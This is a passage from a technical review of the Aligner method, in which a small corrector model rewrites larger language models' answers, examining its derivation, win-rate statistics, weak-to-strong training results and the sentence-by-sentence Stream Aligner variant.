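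$$\pi'(y_c\mid x) \;\ge\; \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o, x)\,\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$$

Next, take the negative logarithm of both sides. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign reverses the inequality. Averaging over the dataset preserves it:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi'(y_c\mid x)\right] \;\le\; -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\right] -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)\right]$$

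The left side is the loss that SFT would minimize if it could train the combined system as a single model. On the right, the last term doesn't contain φ, and the upstream model stays frozen, so this term has no effect on which corrector is best. What remains is the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Aligner}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\right]$$

The bound leaves out the chance of reaching *y_c* from any draft other than the one in the training data. Suppose the upstream model writes draft A 60% of the time and draft B 40% of the time, and the corrector turns A into *y_c* with probability 0.5 and B into *y_c* with probability 0.25. The combined system outputs *y_c* with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, a loss of 0.92. If A is the draft in the training data, the bound includes only the 0.3 from A, which gives a loss of 1.20.

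With real text the gap is enormous, because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely. It is even wider when the upstream model is GPT-4 and the draft in the training data came from Alpaca-7B, because GPT-4 would almost never produce that draft. The inequality still holds, but the bound is so loose that it barely constrains the actual loss. The derivation explains why the objective is reasonable, but only the experiments can show whether a corrector helps an upstream model whose drafts were not in its training data.

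### Learning to copy before learning to correct

Ji and colleagues start with a warm-up that trains the corrector to copy the original answer. They then train it on real corrections, so that it only has to learn when and how to change the answer. They borrowed the idea from residual networks, a design for image recognition in which each layer learns a change to its input instead of a whole new output.

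They tested the warm-up with 2% to 50% of the training data and report that it improved the final corrector. The best amount is unclear, because they put it at 10,000 to 50,000 examples, but 2% to 50% of a 50,000-example dataset is only 1,000 to 25,000.

Copying is also the main reason to think a small model might be good enough. In the light edit above, 27 of the 32 words were already in the corrector's input, so it had to generate only five. Answering from scratch would require knowledge of what works on noisy neighbours, while correcting the answer requires only recognising that cutting cables is a bad idea.

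That argument is convincing for light edits and for replacing a dangerous answer with a refusal, which require little knowledge. It is weaker when the draft contains a subtle factual error, because the corrector must know the right answer to spot the error. The results on knowledge tests fit this. Ji and colleagues report that Aligner-7B raised GPT-4's performance by 0.11% on competition mathematics and 0.72% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, GPT-4 did slightly worse with all three correctors.

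An earlier small rewriting model ran into a similar limit. Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, gave a 250-million-parameter model several drafts by a larger model and trained it to merge and edit them. They tested it on grammar correction, descriptions of restaurants, news summaries and translation, rather than on helpfulness or harmlessness. On grammar correction, where a higher score is better, the gain depended heavily on the size of the upstream model, one of Google's PaLM series:

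| Upstream model | Alone | With the 250M corrector |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 65.4 | 65.2 |

The small model scored 59.4 without drafts. With drafts, it could beat both that score and the 62-billion-parameter model, which suggests that correcting an answer is easier than writing one. But it could not improve on the largest model's answers. On news summaries, the drafts from the 62-billion-parameter model were so poor that the small model did slightly better without them.

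*Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), from around the same time as Aligner, separately proposed reusable alignment models that can be attached to any language model, and trained its own entirely on synthetic data.

### What a net win rate can hide

To score the correctors, GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with the original and judged it better, worse or equal, and human annotators checked its verdicts. Ji and colleagues then calculated the net win rate, which is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including ties:

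$$\omega = \frac{N_w - N_l}{N_w + N_l + N_e}\cdot 100\%$$

Here *N_w*, *N_l* and *N_e* are the numbers of corrected answers that were better, worse and equal. The paper often describes the result as a percentage increase. "GPT-4's helpfulness rose by 17.5%" means that better answers outnumbered worse ones by 17.5% of all comparisons. The figure doesn't measure how much better they were.

The same figure can also describe very different correctors. Here are invented counts for 700 answers:

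| | Better | Equal | Worse | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious corrector | 140 | 560 | 0 | +20% |
| Reckless corrector | 420 | 0 | 280 | +20% |

The reckless corrector damages two answers in every five, yet the two get the same score.

Ji and colleagues used Aligner-7B to correct answers by Llama2-7B-Chat, then compared the corrected answers with uncorrected ones by the larger Llama2-13B-Chat. On one set of prompts, the corrected answers had a net win rate of +9.2% for helpfulness and +11.0% for harmlessness. They were worse in 290 of 699 comparisons for helpfulness, but in only 42 of 698 for harmlessness.

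The paper gives only net figures for its main results, so readers can't tell how many answers the correctors made worse. They probably made many less helpful, because GPT-4 was told to avoid ties when judging. If 8% of the verdicts were ties, as in the comparison above, a net win rate of +18.6% would mean that about 55% of answers got better and 37% got worse.

### Results on 11 upstream models

Ji and colleagues built the 2B corrector on Google's Gemma and the 7B and 13B correctors on Llama 2. They trained each one once and applied it unchanged to all 11 upstream models. The averages were:

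| Test | 2B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy in replies to emotional messages | +66.6% | +82.5% | +85.6% |
| Quality of dialogue summaries | +36.4% | +55.2% | +59.8% |
| Helpfulness, BeaverTails | +17.0% | +27.6% | +22.4% |
| Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | +18.8% | +16.1% | +17.9% |
| Harmlessness, BeaverTails | +19.7% | +21.2% | +24.5% |
| Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | +23.4% | +26.4% | +27.4% |
| Reliability, TruthfulQA | +4.5% | +4.0% | +6.0% |

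BeaverTails and HarmfulQA each supplied 700 prompts, most of them designed to draw out harmful answers.

The paper gives two averages for how much Aligner-7B improves helpfulness. The abstract gives 68.9%, the mean of the empathy and summary results (82.5% and 55.2%). The results section gives 21.9%, the mean of the helpfulness results on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA (27.6% and 16.1%). The first version of the abstract, as quoted in the newsletter post *'Aligner', Debate, and the Unknowable*, also used the lower figure. The average improvement in harmlessness is 23.8%. The conference version of the abstract has 22.8%, apparently a misprint.

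The 21.9% figure is more useful for judging weak supervision, because it comes from the same prompts as the harmlessness score. The empathy result is less impressive than it looks. Ji and colleagues set aside 4,300 training prompts from the same collection of emotional messages, so the correctors had probably been trained on this type of prompt. The test also rewards warmth, which is easy to add. When a parent wrote that their daughter had secretly watched videos, Alpaca-7B replied with one sentence telling them to take the tablet away, and Aligner-7B rewrote it as a sympathetic paragraph about communication.

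Larger correctors did better on empathy, summaries and harmlessness, but not consistently on helpfulness. The 2B model comes from a different family, so the correctors differ in more than size.

The averages also conceal large differences between upstream models. For Aligner-7B, the results on the two safety sets were:

| Upstream model | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA |
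|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +16.3% | +25.8% | +28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | +9.3% | +8.4% | +9.3% | +7.0% |
| Claude 2 | +58.4% | +69.4% | +30.3% | +42.1% |
| Beaver-7B | +21.9% | +8.9% | +12.0% | +6.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9% | +38.2% | +47.0% | +70.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | +26.4% | +12.0% | +15.9% | +29.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | +37.6% | +21.9% | +16.6% | +18.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | +51.0% | −1.0% | +55.9% | +33.6% |
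| Llama2-7B-Chat | +19.9% | −5.7% | +7.4% | +22.1% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +20.1% | +15.5% | +10.3% | +28.6% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2% | −6.6% | +2.4% | +4.1% |

Four of these upstream models are no larger than the corrector, so they don't really test weak supervision. Excluding them barely changes the averages, which are about 23% for helpfulness and 22% for harmlessness across the other seven.

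Harmlessness improved in every case, and most for Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-33B, which had no dedicated safety training. Llama2-70B-Chat had the least to gain. By the paper's scores, its answers were already safer on average than the training examples the corrector learned to imitate.

With Aligner-7B, Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness fell by 6.6% on HarmfulQA and rose by 5.2% on BeaverTails, an average slightly below zero. Either change alone could be due to chance, which can move a net win rate by about seven points in either direction with 700 prompts and few ties. Still, these results contradict the paper's statement that Aligner-7B significantly improved this model's helpfulness. On HarmfulQA, the 2B corrector raised helpfulness by 21.3% and the 13B corrector raised it by 6.3%. The spread across the three correctors is too wide to be chance, so it is hard to predict how a given corrector will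 affect a given model.

Claude 2 accounts for a good part of the average helpfulness gain, which falls from 21.9% to 17.6% without it. Correction raised the average length of Claude 2's answers from 26 to 90, and of GPT-4's from 80 to 128. Many of the short original answers were probably refusals. When someone asked GPT-4 for brothels in Tokyo, it declined in one sentence, and Aligner-13B replaced this with a paragraph that also declined but suggested joining a community group. A judge may well call that more helpful, although the user still has no answer. Longer answers can't explain every gain, since Vicuna-33B's answers became slightly shorter and still gained 51% in helpfulness on BeaverTails.

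GPT-4 may also be a biased judge, because it wrote most of the corrections that the small models imitate. To check, Ji and colleagues had people compare original answers with Aligner-2B's corrections without knowing which was which. For the four upstream models they tested, the human net win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness were within four points of GPT-4's.

The gains for a strong model were smaller outside the safety sets. Aligner-2B raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.0% to 58.3%. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, Aligner-7B gave GPT-4 a net gain of 5%, or four questions.

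### GPT-4 did better on helpfulness by criticizing itself

An upstream model can also revise its own answers, which requires no corrector at all. Ji and colleagues tried two versions of this. In one, they prompted the model to revise its answer using the instructions from *Constitutional AI*, without any of the training in that method. In the other, the model wrote a critique of its answer and then improved it. The table gives helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

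| Upstream model | *Constitutional AI* prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0% / +9.7% | +26.6% / +15.3% | +17.5% / +26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B | +20.0% / +24.1% | +30.1% / +14.4% | +36.6% / +58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | +5.0% / +7.7% | +12.8% / −11.6% | +15.4% / +9.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5% / +27.4% | +15.0% / +11.1% | +17.8% / +19.5% |

The paper's conclusion that Aligner beats both methods on helpfulness and harmlessness holds for the two 7-billion-parameter models, but not for GPT-4 or Llama2-13B-Chat. GPT-4 gained more helpfulness from either kind of self-revision than from Aligner-7B, and Llama2-13B-Chat gained more harmlessness from the *Constitutional AI* prompts.

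The GPT-4 row matters most for weak supervision because it has the largest difference in ability between the corrector and the upstream model. GPT-4 could make its answers more helpful in ways that the small corrector missed. The corrector did much better on harmlessness than GPT-4 did alone. One model is limited evidence, but it makes sense that helpfulness would depend more on knowledge, while harmlessness depends more on applying a standard that a small model can learn from examples.

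### Early layers set the degree of correction

Ji and colleagues also examined Aligner-7B's internal activity to find out what determines whether it copies, lightly edits or rewrites an answer. They recorded this activity once with the original answer as the output and once with the correction. They used the main direction in which the two sets of recordings differed as a "correction vector".

Ji and colleagues first measured how strongly the vector was present in each layer as the corrector wrote its first 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They compared an example where the corrector made substantial changes with one where it mostly copied the draft, and the vector's strength differed mainly in the early layers. They concluded that the early layers determine how much to correct, based on the draft's quality, and that the middle and late layers make the correction.

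Second, they added or subtracted the vector while the corrector was writing and measured how much its output differed from the draft. They counted the token edits needed to turn one text into the other and divided by the length of the draft. A perfect copy would score 0, and the light edit of the neighbour answer would score 5/32, or 0.16, if each word counted as one token. The score rose almost linearly with the amount of the vector they added (R² of 0.93). At the lowest setting the corrector copied the draft, and at the highest it changed far more than usual.

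The second experiment is good evidence that a single direction inside the model controls how heavily it edits. The evidence for the claim about early layers is weaker, because the published scans cover only two question-and-answer pairs. Neither experiment tested whether the corrector edits the right amount. The vector might still be useful, for example to make a corrector edit less when the upstream model is already safe.

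### Correctors trained on ordinary preference pairs

A preference dataset can also train a corrector, with the rejected answer as the draft and the preferred answer as the correction. This requires no new corrections, and no GPT-4 if the answers and labels come from elsewhere. Ji and colleagues trained a corrector this way on HH-RLHF, then compared Alpaca-7B's corrected answers with answers from Alpaca-7B after RLHF on the same data. The corrected answers were better by 9.6% on helpfulness and 3.4% on harmlessness. But Alpaca-7B is among the weakest of the 11 upstream models, so its answers had a lot of room for improvement.

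A later test on better models went badly. In *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025), a team from People's Daily Online and the University of Science and Technology of China trained Aligner-style correctors on HH-RLHF and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4 then compared the results with the human-preferred answers in the dataset. The win rates, adjusted for length, were:

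| Upstream model | Corrector | Helpfulness, before and after | Harmlessness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 1B | 58.6% → 50.5% | 65.3% → 48.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after DPO | 1B | 68.0% → 55.3% | 73.1% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after SFT | 3B | 61.5% → 60.4% | 61.0% → 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after DPO | 3B | 74.5% → 60.1% | 71.4% → 62.3% |

All eight scores fell. On helpfulness, the DPO-trained models ended up close to what a small model scores by itself. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO scored 56.1% alone, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.8%. The correctors seem to have largely replaced the strong models' answers with answers about as good as their own.

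The team attributes this to a mismatch between training and use. The corrector was trained only on rejected answers as drafts, but in use it received answers from a well-trained model, which look quite different. The data probably contributed too. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer is a separate response to the same prompt, not an edit of the rejected one. Such pairs include few examples of copying most of a draft and fixing one sentence, so a corrector trained on them learns to write a new answer each time.

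These results call for some caution, because the team was promoting a competing method and had no particular reason to make Aligner perform well. The team's correctors were also smaller than most of Ji and colleagues', and the paper doesn't mention a warm-up. Even so, correction did more harm than good in the closest thing to a test of Aligner that uses no GPT-4 edits and corrects models stronger than Alpaca-7B.

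### Costs and limits

Aligner runs two models for every answer. The corrector has to generate the whole text again even when it changes nothing. The user also can't see the first word until the upstream model has finished its draft, which causes a noticeable delay for long answers. *Stream Aligner* (2025) can reduce this delay by correcting each sentence as the upstream model writes it. A developer can also avoid running a second model for each answer by training the upstream model on corrected answers.

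Aligner saves training resources because the corrector's size doesn't depend on the upstream model's, and one corrector can serve many models. Ji and colleagues estimate that for a 70-billion-parameter upstream model, DPO would need about 11 times the training resources of Aligner-7B, and RLHF about 22 times.

The computation used for a corrector could also go towards a larger upstream model. Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner-7B has 14 billion parameters in total, and its answers were more helpful and more harmless than those of Llama2-13B-Chat. Llama2-13B-Chat with Aligner-13B, at 26 billion in total, came slightly behind Llama2-70B-Chat on both measures. A corrector therefore seems a reasonable use of extra computation for models of that generation.

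Ji and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. This is a serious gap for a chat assistant, since a user's third message often depends on what the assistant said earlier. The upstream model may refer to something the corrector removed if the conversation history contains its original drafts, while a history of corrected versions makes it continue from answers it didn't write. Many HH-RLHF conversations run to several turns, so the 2025 test included some multi-turn prompts, but there are no separate results for them.

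## Training stronger models on corrected answers

Instead of running a corrector on every answer, a developer can also use it once to rewrite a large batch of answers, then train the strong model on the results. Ji and colleagues tried this on models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' answers were at least as harmless as the corrected answers, but less helpful. Training the smallest model on preference pairs made it much less helpful.

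### From one correction to training data

Each example consists of a prompt *x*, a draft *y_o* and the corrector's version *ŷ_c*. The hat distinguishes this version from the GPT-4 and human corrections used to train the corrector. In the noisy neighbour case, the draft ends by suggesting that the user cut the speaker cable, and the light edit suggests asking the council about noise rules instead.

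SFT throws the draft away and trains the student to write the corrected answer from the prompt alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(\hat{y}_c\mid x)\right]$$

RLHF and DPO keep the draft and turn the triple into a preference pair, with the corrected answer labeled as preferred. Nobody checks whether it is better, so a correction that makes an answer less helpful, as many of Aligner's probably do, is still treated as an improvement.

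A weak model that corrects a draft can keep the good parts, so the training text can combine the strong model's knowledge with the weak model's judgment of what is harmful. A weak model that answers from scratch can use only its own knowledge. The advantage disappears if the strong model didn't write the draft.

### Results at three sizes

GPT-4 compared each student's answers before and after training on the 1,400 BeaverTails and HarmfulQA prompts. The net win rates, averaged over the two sets, were:

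| Student | Corrector | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | Aligner-13B | SFT | +8.2% | +61.6% |

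The 70B result matters most for weak supervision because the student is more than five times the size of its corrector. Training made 925 of the student's answers less harmful and 63 more harmful. It made 714 more helpful and 601 less helpful. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but more than two answers in five became less helpful.

The students' starting point explains much of the harmlessness gain. Ji and colleagues made the largest student, which an earlier version of the paper calls "Llama2-70B", by fine-tuning the raw Llama 2 model on 52,000 examples of following instructions, with no safety training. Meta's own chat model, Llama2-70B-Chat, had been through safety training, and correcting its answers with Aligner-13B raised their harmlessness by only 4.7%.

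Alpaca2-13B, fine-tuned on corrected answers, was 20.8% ahead of Meta's Llama2-13B-Chat on harmlessness but 11.4% behind on helpfulness. The 7B version was 17.5% ahead of its Meta counterpart on harmlessness but 30.0% behind on helpfulness. Nearly all of the safety advantage came from HarmfulQA, since on BeaverTails both fine-tuned models were within about four points of Meta's. Matching a commercial model's safety with plain fine-tuning on a small model's corrections is still a respectable result.

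The 13B results look mixed, partly because the table probably contains a mistake. For the RLHF student on BeaverTails, it lists 349 wins, 324 ties and 27 losses for helpfulness, and 383 wins, 50 ties and 246 losses for harmlessness. In every other before-and-after comparison, harmlessness has many ties and few losses, while helpfulness has few ties and many losses. If the two entries were swapped, RLHF improved the 13B student's helpfulness by about 8.7% and its harmlessness by 56.8%. The 13B results would then be more orderly, with SFT best for helpfulness, DPO best for harmlessness and RLHF second or third on each.

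### Training the student or keeping the corrector

A developer with a working corrector could also leave the strong model alone and correct its answers as they come. Ji and colleagues compared the two options for the SFT students. Each cell gives helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

| Student | Original answers, corrected | Student after SFT on corrections | Trained student against corrected originals |
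|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +6.2% / +64.6% | +14.0% / +63.7% | −15.1% / +5.4% |
| Alpaca2-13B | +39.8% / +59.8% | +28.4% / +59.6% | −10.4% / +4.1% |
| Alpaca2-70B | +38.3% / +58.6% | +8.2% / +61.6% | −53.1% / +8.9% |

The first two columns of results use the untrained student's own answers as the baseline. The trained students kept all of the harmlessness of the corrected answers, and were slightly safer than the corrected originals in direct comparison, but they lost much of the helpfulness. For the 70B model, GPT-4 rated the corrected original more helpful in 991 comparisons and the trained student in only 248. Anyone with the resources to run Aligner-13B behind a 70B model would therefore get more helpful answers that way.

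Training removes the delay and expense of running a second model, but the developer has to repeat it for every new student. In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to avoid repeating the training, among other problems, by using an alignment module that doesn't depend on the upstream model's parameters.

The two options can be combined by having the corrector revise the trained student's answers. This raised the 70B student's helpfulness by 8.9%, but left it 50.1% behind the untrained model with a corrector. The result matters for a 2018 proposal called iterated distillation and amplification. A model with some outside help produces better answers than it could alone, the next model learns to give those answers unaided, and the cycle repeats. Progress depends on each assisted model being better than the last. With Aligner as the outside help, the second assisted model was safer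 than the first but less helpful at all three sizes. Ji and colleagues attribute the lower helpfulness to the trained students' tendency to give cautious, general answers.

In the Alpaca-7B row, correction improved helpfulness by 6.2%, compared with 36.5% in the main results, supposedly with the same corrector. The row's figures are almost identical to Aligner-13B's main results for Alpaca-7B (+6.0% and +64.6%), so the team may have used the larger corrector here and mislabelled it.

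### Who wrote the drafts?

The paper presents the method as a weak model improving a strong model's own answers. But according to a note under the results table, Alpaca-7B wrote the drafts and Aligner-7B corrected them. The note mentions no exception for the 13B and 70B students.

An earlier version of the paper has the same note, but its discussion of related work attributes the drafts to "the original strong models (e.g., Llama2-70B)". The note also can't be entirely right, because it mentions only Aligner-7B, while the table names Aligner-13B as the 70B student's corrector. Alpaca-7B was both the student and the model that wrote the drafts, so the question of which model wrote them matters only for the larger students, where it changes what the experiment tested.

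If the note is right, the 70B student learned from answers that a 7-billion-parameter model drafted and a small corrector revised, not from improved versions of its own answers. That is close to having a weak model answer from scratch in two steps. None of the strong model's knowledge would have entered the training text, so the training would lack the main advantage of correction. But this would be a stricter test of weak supervision than the one the paper describes, and the 70B student still improved on both measures.

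The results are mixed evidence on whether the students trained on repaired Alpaca-7B answers or on their own corrected answers. A 70B model that imitates repaired Alpaca-7B answers should be much less helpful than one whose own answers are repaired, and the 53.1% deficit in the table above fits this well. If each student had learned from its own corrected answers, the largest would have no obvious reason to fall so much further behind than the other two. But DPO reduced the 7B student's helpfulness by 51.3% and the 13B student's by only 9.6%, even though both trained on the same pairs under the note's account. Better pairs for the 13B student would explain this difference more easily, although its greater ability might also have limited the loss.

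The note contains a second problem, which affects every student. The prompts came from the 50,000 examples used to train Aligner, so Aligner had already trained on a correction by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat or a human for each prompt, in some cases perhaps for the same draft. Its corrections were probably better than they would be on new prompts, and some may have been close to GPT-4's wording. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by having the weak model label only data it hadn't trained on.

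Ji and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Alpaca-7B on the 50,000 original corrections and another on corrections by Aligner, which had learned from the originals. They compared the helpfulness of each version with that of Alpaca-7B answers corrected by Aligner. The version trained on the originals trailed by 2.4% on BeaverTails and 23.1% on HarmfulQA, and the version trained on Aligner's corrections trailed by 6.7% and 23.4%. This indirect comparison suggests that Aligner's corrections were almost as useful for training as the originals, though the shared prompts must have helped. The researchers did not compare the two as training data for the larger students.

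### Did the students just learn to refuse?

Ji and colleagues suggest that safety improved more than helpfulness because safety is easier to judge and a model can improve it simply by refusing to answer. Refusing works well on this test because a refusal of such provocative prompts is nearly always safer than what an untrained Alpaca model would write. GPT-4 is instructed to disregard safety when scoring helpfulness, so a detailed harmful answer should beat a refusal on that measure. A student that refused everything would therefore score much higher on harmlessness and much lower on helpfulness.

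That resembles the effect of DPO and RLHF on Alpaca-7B. The three training methods ended up within seven points of one another on harmlessness but 65 points apart on helpfulness, so an answer to these prompts evidently doesn't have to be good to be harmless.

Refusal can't be the whole explanation, though. DPO made Alpaca-7B's answers less harmful on 947 prompts and more harmful on 148, while SFT made them less harmful on 926 and more harmful on only 36. A polite refusal should almost never be more harmful than the answer it replaces, so the DPO student must also have been doing something else, such as writing garbled or evasive text. The 13B student fits the refusal explanation better. DPO made 998 of its answers less harmful and only 40 more harmful, and reduced its helpfulness modestly.

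SFT students can't have relied on refusal alone either, because they became more helpful even by a standard that ignores safety. This may be partly because Alpaca's original answers often lacked detail. Alpaca-7B's bare list of ways to hit someone, for example, is not very helpful even by that standard.

The same scoring rule may make the helpfulness losses look worse than they are for ordinary users. It counts withholding a methamphetamine recipe as a loss, although safety training is meant to produce that refusal. In daily use, it would matter more whether the DPO student also refuses harmless requests, which these prompts can't test.

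### Why preference training cost more helpfulness

Ji and colleagues think SFT does better because it is more direct. They suspect that fitting a reward model and then optimizing against it adds noise and loses information. This might explain the RLHF results, but DPO has no separate reward model and still did worse on helpfulness than RLHF for both students.

The stronger model's low helpfulness doesn't seem to come from the weak corrector, because DPO also produced a safe but unhelpful model from much better supervision. When the team trained Alpaca-7B with DPO on the original corrections, mostly by GPT-4 and humans, its answers were as harmless as Aligner-corrected answers but trailed them in helpfulness by 24.1% on BeaverTails and 49.1% on HarmfulQA.

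A more likely cause is the content of the pairs. On the test prompts, the corrected Alpaca-7B answers were less harmful than the drafts in 906 comparisons and more harmful in two. They were more helpful in 470 and less helpful in 385. If the training pairs were similar, always choosing the corrected answer taught the student a lot about avoiding harm but almost nothing about being helpful. Bai and colleagues had found that preference models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness do badly on the other.

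Light edits make this worse, because DPO ignores any opening that the two answers share. Write Δ_t for how much more likely the student makes word *t* than its frozen starting copy does, measured as a difference in log-probability. If the first *k* words of the draft and the correction are identical, their terms cancel in the DPO loss:

$$\sum_{t}\Delta_t(\hat{y}_c) - \sum_{t}\Delta_t(y_o) \;=\; \sum_{t>k}\Delta_t(\hat{y}_c) - \sum_{t>k}\Delta_t(y_o)$$

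The draft and the light edit about the neighbour have the same first 26 words, which contain all the advice about talking, keeping a log and going to the landlord. SFT trains the student to write all 32 words of the edit. DPO trains it only on the last six, to prefer asking the council over cutting a cable, so the student learns what to avoid but gets no practice in giving the useful advice.

This explains why DPO wouldn't teach helpfulness, but for helpfulness to fall, the model must also have applied what it learned about avoiding harm to parts of the answer that were fine. The published figures aren't enough to confirm this. Preference training doesn't always lower helpfulness, however. In Tao and Li's experiment, DPO without SFT raised the student's overall score, using pairs of separately written answers that differed in quality as well as safety.

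### Three rounds of corrected answers

Developers of chat models often repeat preference training several times. One danger is that the preference data stops resembling what the current model writes. The reward model's errors then accumulate from round to round, and training may end up rewarding something irrelevant, such as length. Ji and colleagues proposed using a corrector to keep the data close to the student. Each round went as follows:

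1. Train a corrector on that round's preference data.
2. Let the student answer prompts, and have the corrector rewrite its answers.
3. Pair each answer with its rewrite, mark the rewrite as better, and train the student on these pairs.

They ran three rounds on Alpaca2-7B with preference data from PKU-SafeRLHF. For comparison, they trained the same model with three rounds of ordinary RLHF and three of ordinary DPO on the same data. The model trained on corrected answers became safer, and its helpfulness rose in every round. The ordinary methods made the model more helpful but left its answers unsafe.

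Here the student clearly wrote the drafts, so this experiment may follow the described method more closely than the 70B experiment did. The result is also the opposite of the earlier one, in which preference training on corrections made Alpaca-7B much less helpful. The difference could come from the correctors' training data. The original Aligner learned largely from editors who were told to remove harm and change as little as possible. The correctors in the three-round experiment learned from whole answers that annotators had preferred, so their rewrites could also differ from the drafts in helpfulness.

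The ordinary methods may have done poorly on safety because their models learned only from PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness labels, which don't reward safety. But the correctors learned from the same preference data, so this wouldn't explain why the stronger model trained on their answers improved in both helpfulness and safety.

The experiment provides limited evidence about weak supervision because the student, at 7 billion parameters, is no larger than Aligner-7B. Each round also added new preference data from human and AI annotators. The correctors mainly contributed by turning the annotators' judgments into examples that resembled the student's own writing.

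## Correcting while the strong model writes

A small model that corrects a stronger model's answer during writing can fix an early mistake and leave the rest to the stronger model. If it waits for the finished answer, and the mistake was in the first sentence, it has to write most of the replacement itself, using only its own knowledge.

### Stream Aligner corrects one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* comes from the Peking University group that built Aligner, the corrector that rewrites whole answers. It works in a loop:

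1. The upstream model writes the next sentence of its answer.
2. The corrector reads the prompt, the answer so far and the new sentence. It copies the sentence if it is good and rewrites it if it isn't.
3. The system adds the corrector's version to the answer and discards the upstream model's sentence.
4. The upstream model continues from the corrected text.

The loop stops when the corrector returns nothing or the answer reaches its maximum length. The training objective is Aligner's, with single sentences in place of whole answers and the answer so far, *p*, as an extra input:

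$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(s_c\mid s_o, p, x)\right]$$

Here *s_o* is the original sentence and *s_c* its correction.

Correcting a sentence affects everything after it because a language model generates each sentence based on the earlier ones. Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour's loud music, and the strong model opens with "The surest fix is to put their speakers out of action." It would probably go on to explain how. If the small corrector changes the opening to "The surest fix is a friendly talk about which hours are the problem," the strong model will probably continue with when to knock and what to say. The corrector only has to identify sabotage as a bad idea, and the strong model provides the practical advice.

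An invented example shows how much an opening sentence can affect the rest of an answer. The upstream model writes a bad opening 30% of the time. A bad opening leads to a harmful answer in 90% of cases, and a good opening does so in 5%, so 30.5% of all answers are harmful. If a corrector repairs two-thirds of the bad openings and changes nothing else, the share falls to 13.5%. But the corrector's mistakes also affect the rest of the answer. If it turns a good opening into a refusal, the strong model will probably keep refusing.

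### Results with a 2B corrector and a 70B upstream model

The main chat test paired a 2-billion-parameter corrector with Llama2-70B-Chat, which is 35 times as large. GPT-4 compared the corrected answers with the model's ordinary ones. The team tried two versions, the loop above and a variant in which the corrector finishes the answer alone after the last round of correction. The net win rates give helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

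| Rounds of correction | Upstream model keeps writing | Corrector finishes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63.2% / −29.2% | +40.5% / +10.0% |
| 3 | +76.1% / +9.7% | +46.4% / +50.0% |
| 5 | +62.7% / −13.0% | +51.6% / +33.3% |
| 7 | +41.2% / +36.0% | +29.7% / +24.1% |
| 10 | +9.9% / +22.2% | +7.5% / +28.0% |

The abstract reports a maximum improvement of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. Both figures come from round seven, the best round for harmlessness. In six of the seven rounds from zero to six, the main version made the answers more harmful. Helpfulness peaked at round three and then fell, which the team attributes to answers becoming too long.

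The harmlessness scores vary so much that they probably come from far fewer comparisons than the 700 test prompts would allow. Of the 21 published values, 20 match a fraction with a denominator of 36 or less, such as 9/25 for +36.0% and −3/23 for −13.0%. Only about two in five would match by chance. A few dozen comparisons per round can show little more than that harmlessness tended to be better in the later rounds.

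The second version's results are weak evidence that the strong model's knowledge improved the answers. After one round, a 2B model finishing the answer by itself was already 40.5% ahead of Llama2-70B-Chat on helpfulness. Llama2-70B-Chat is cautious, so a small model may win on these prompts simply by saying more.

Whole-answer correction scored +21.3% on helpfulness and +7.2% on harmlessness, less than Stream Aligner at round seven, but the comparison may not be like for like. The 21.3% matches exactly what Ji and colleagues reported for their 2B Aligner on the same upstream model with HarmfulQA prompts, whereas Stream Aligner's test prompts came from another dataset. The correctors' training data also came from different sources. Stream Aligner was trained on sentences rewritten by GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, with no human editors, so it relied even more on strong models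 for supervision than Aligner did.

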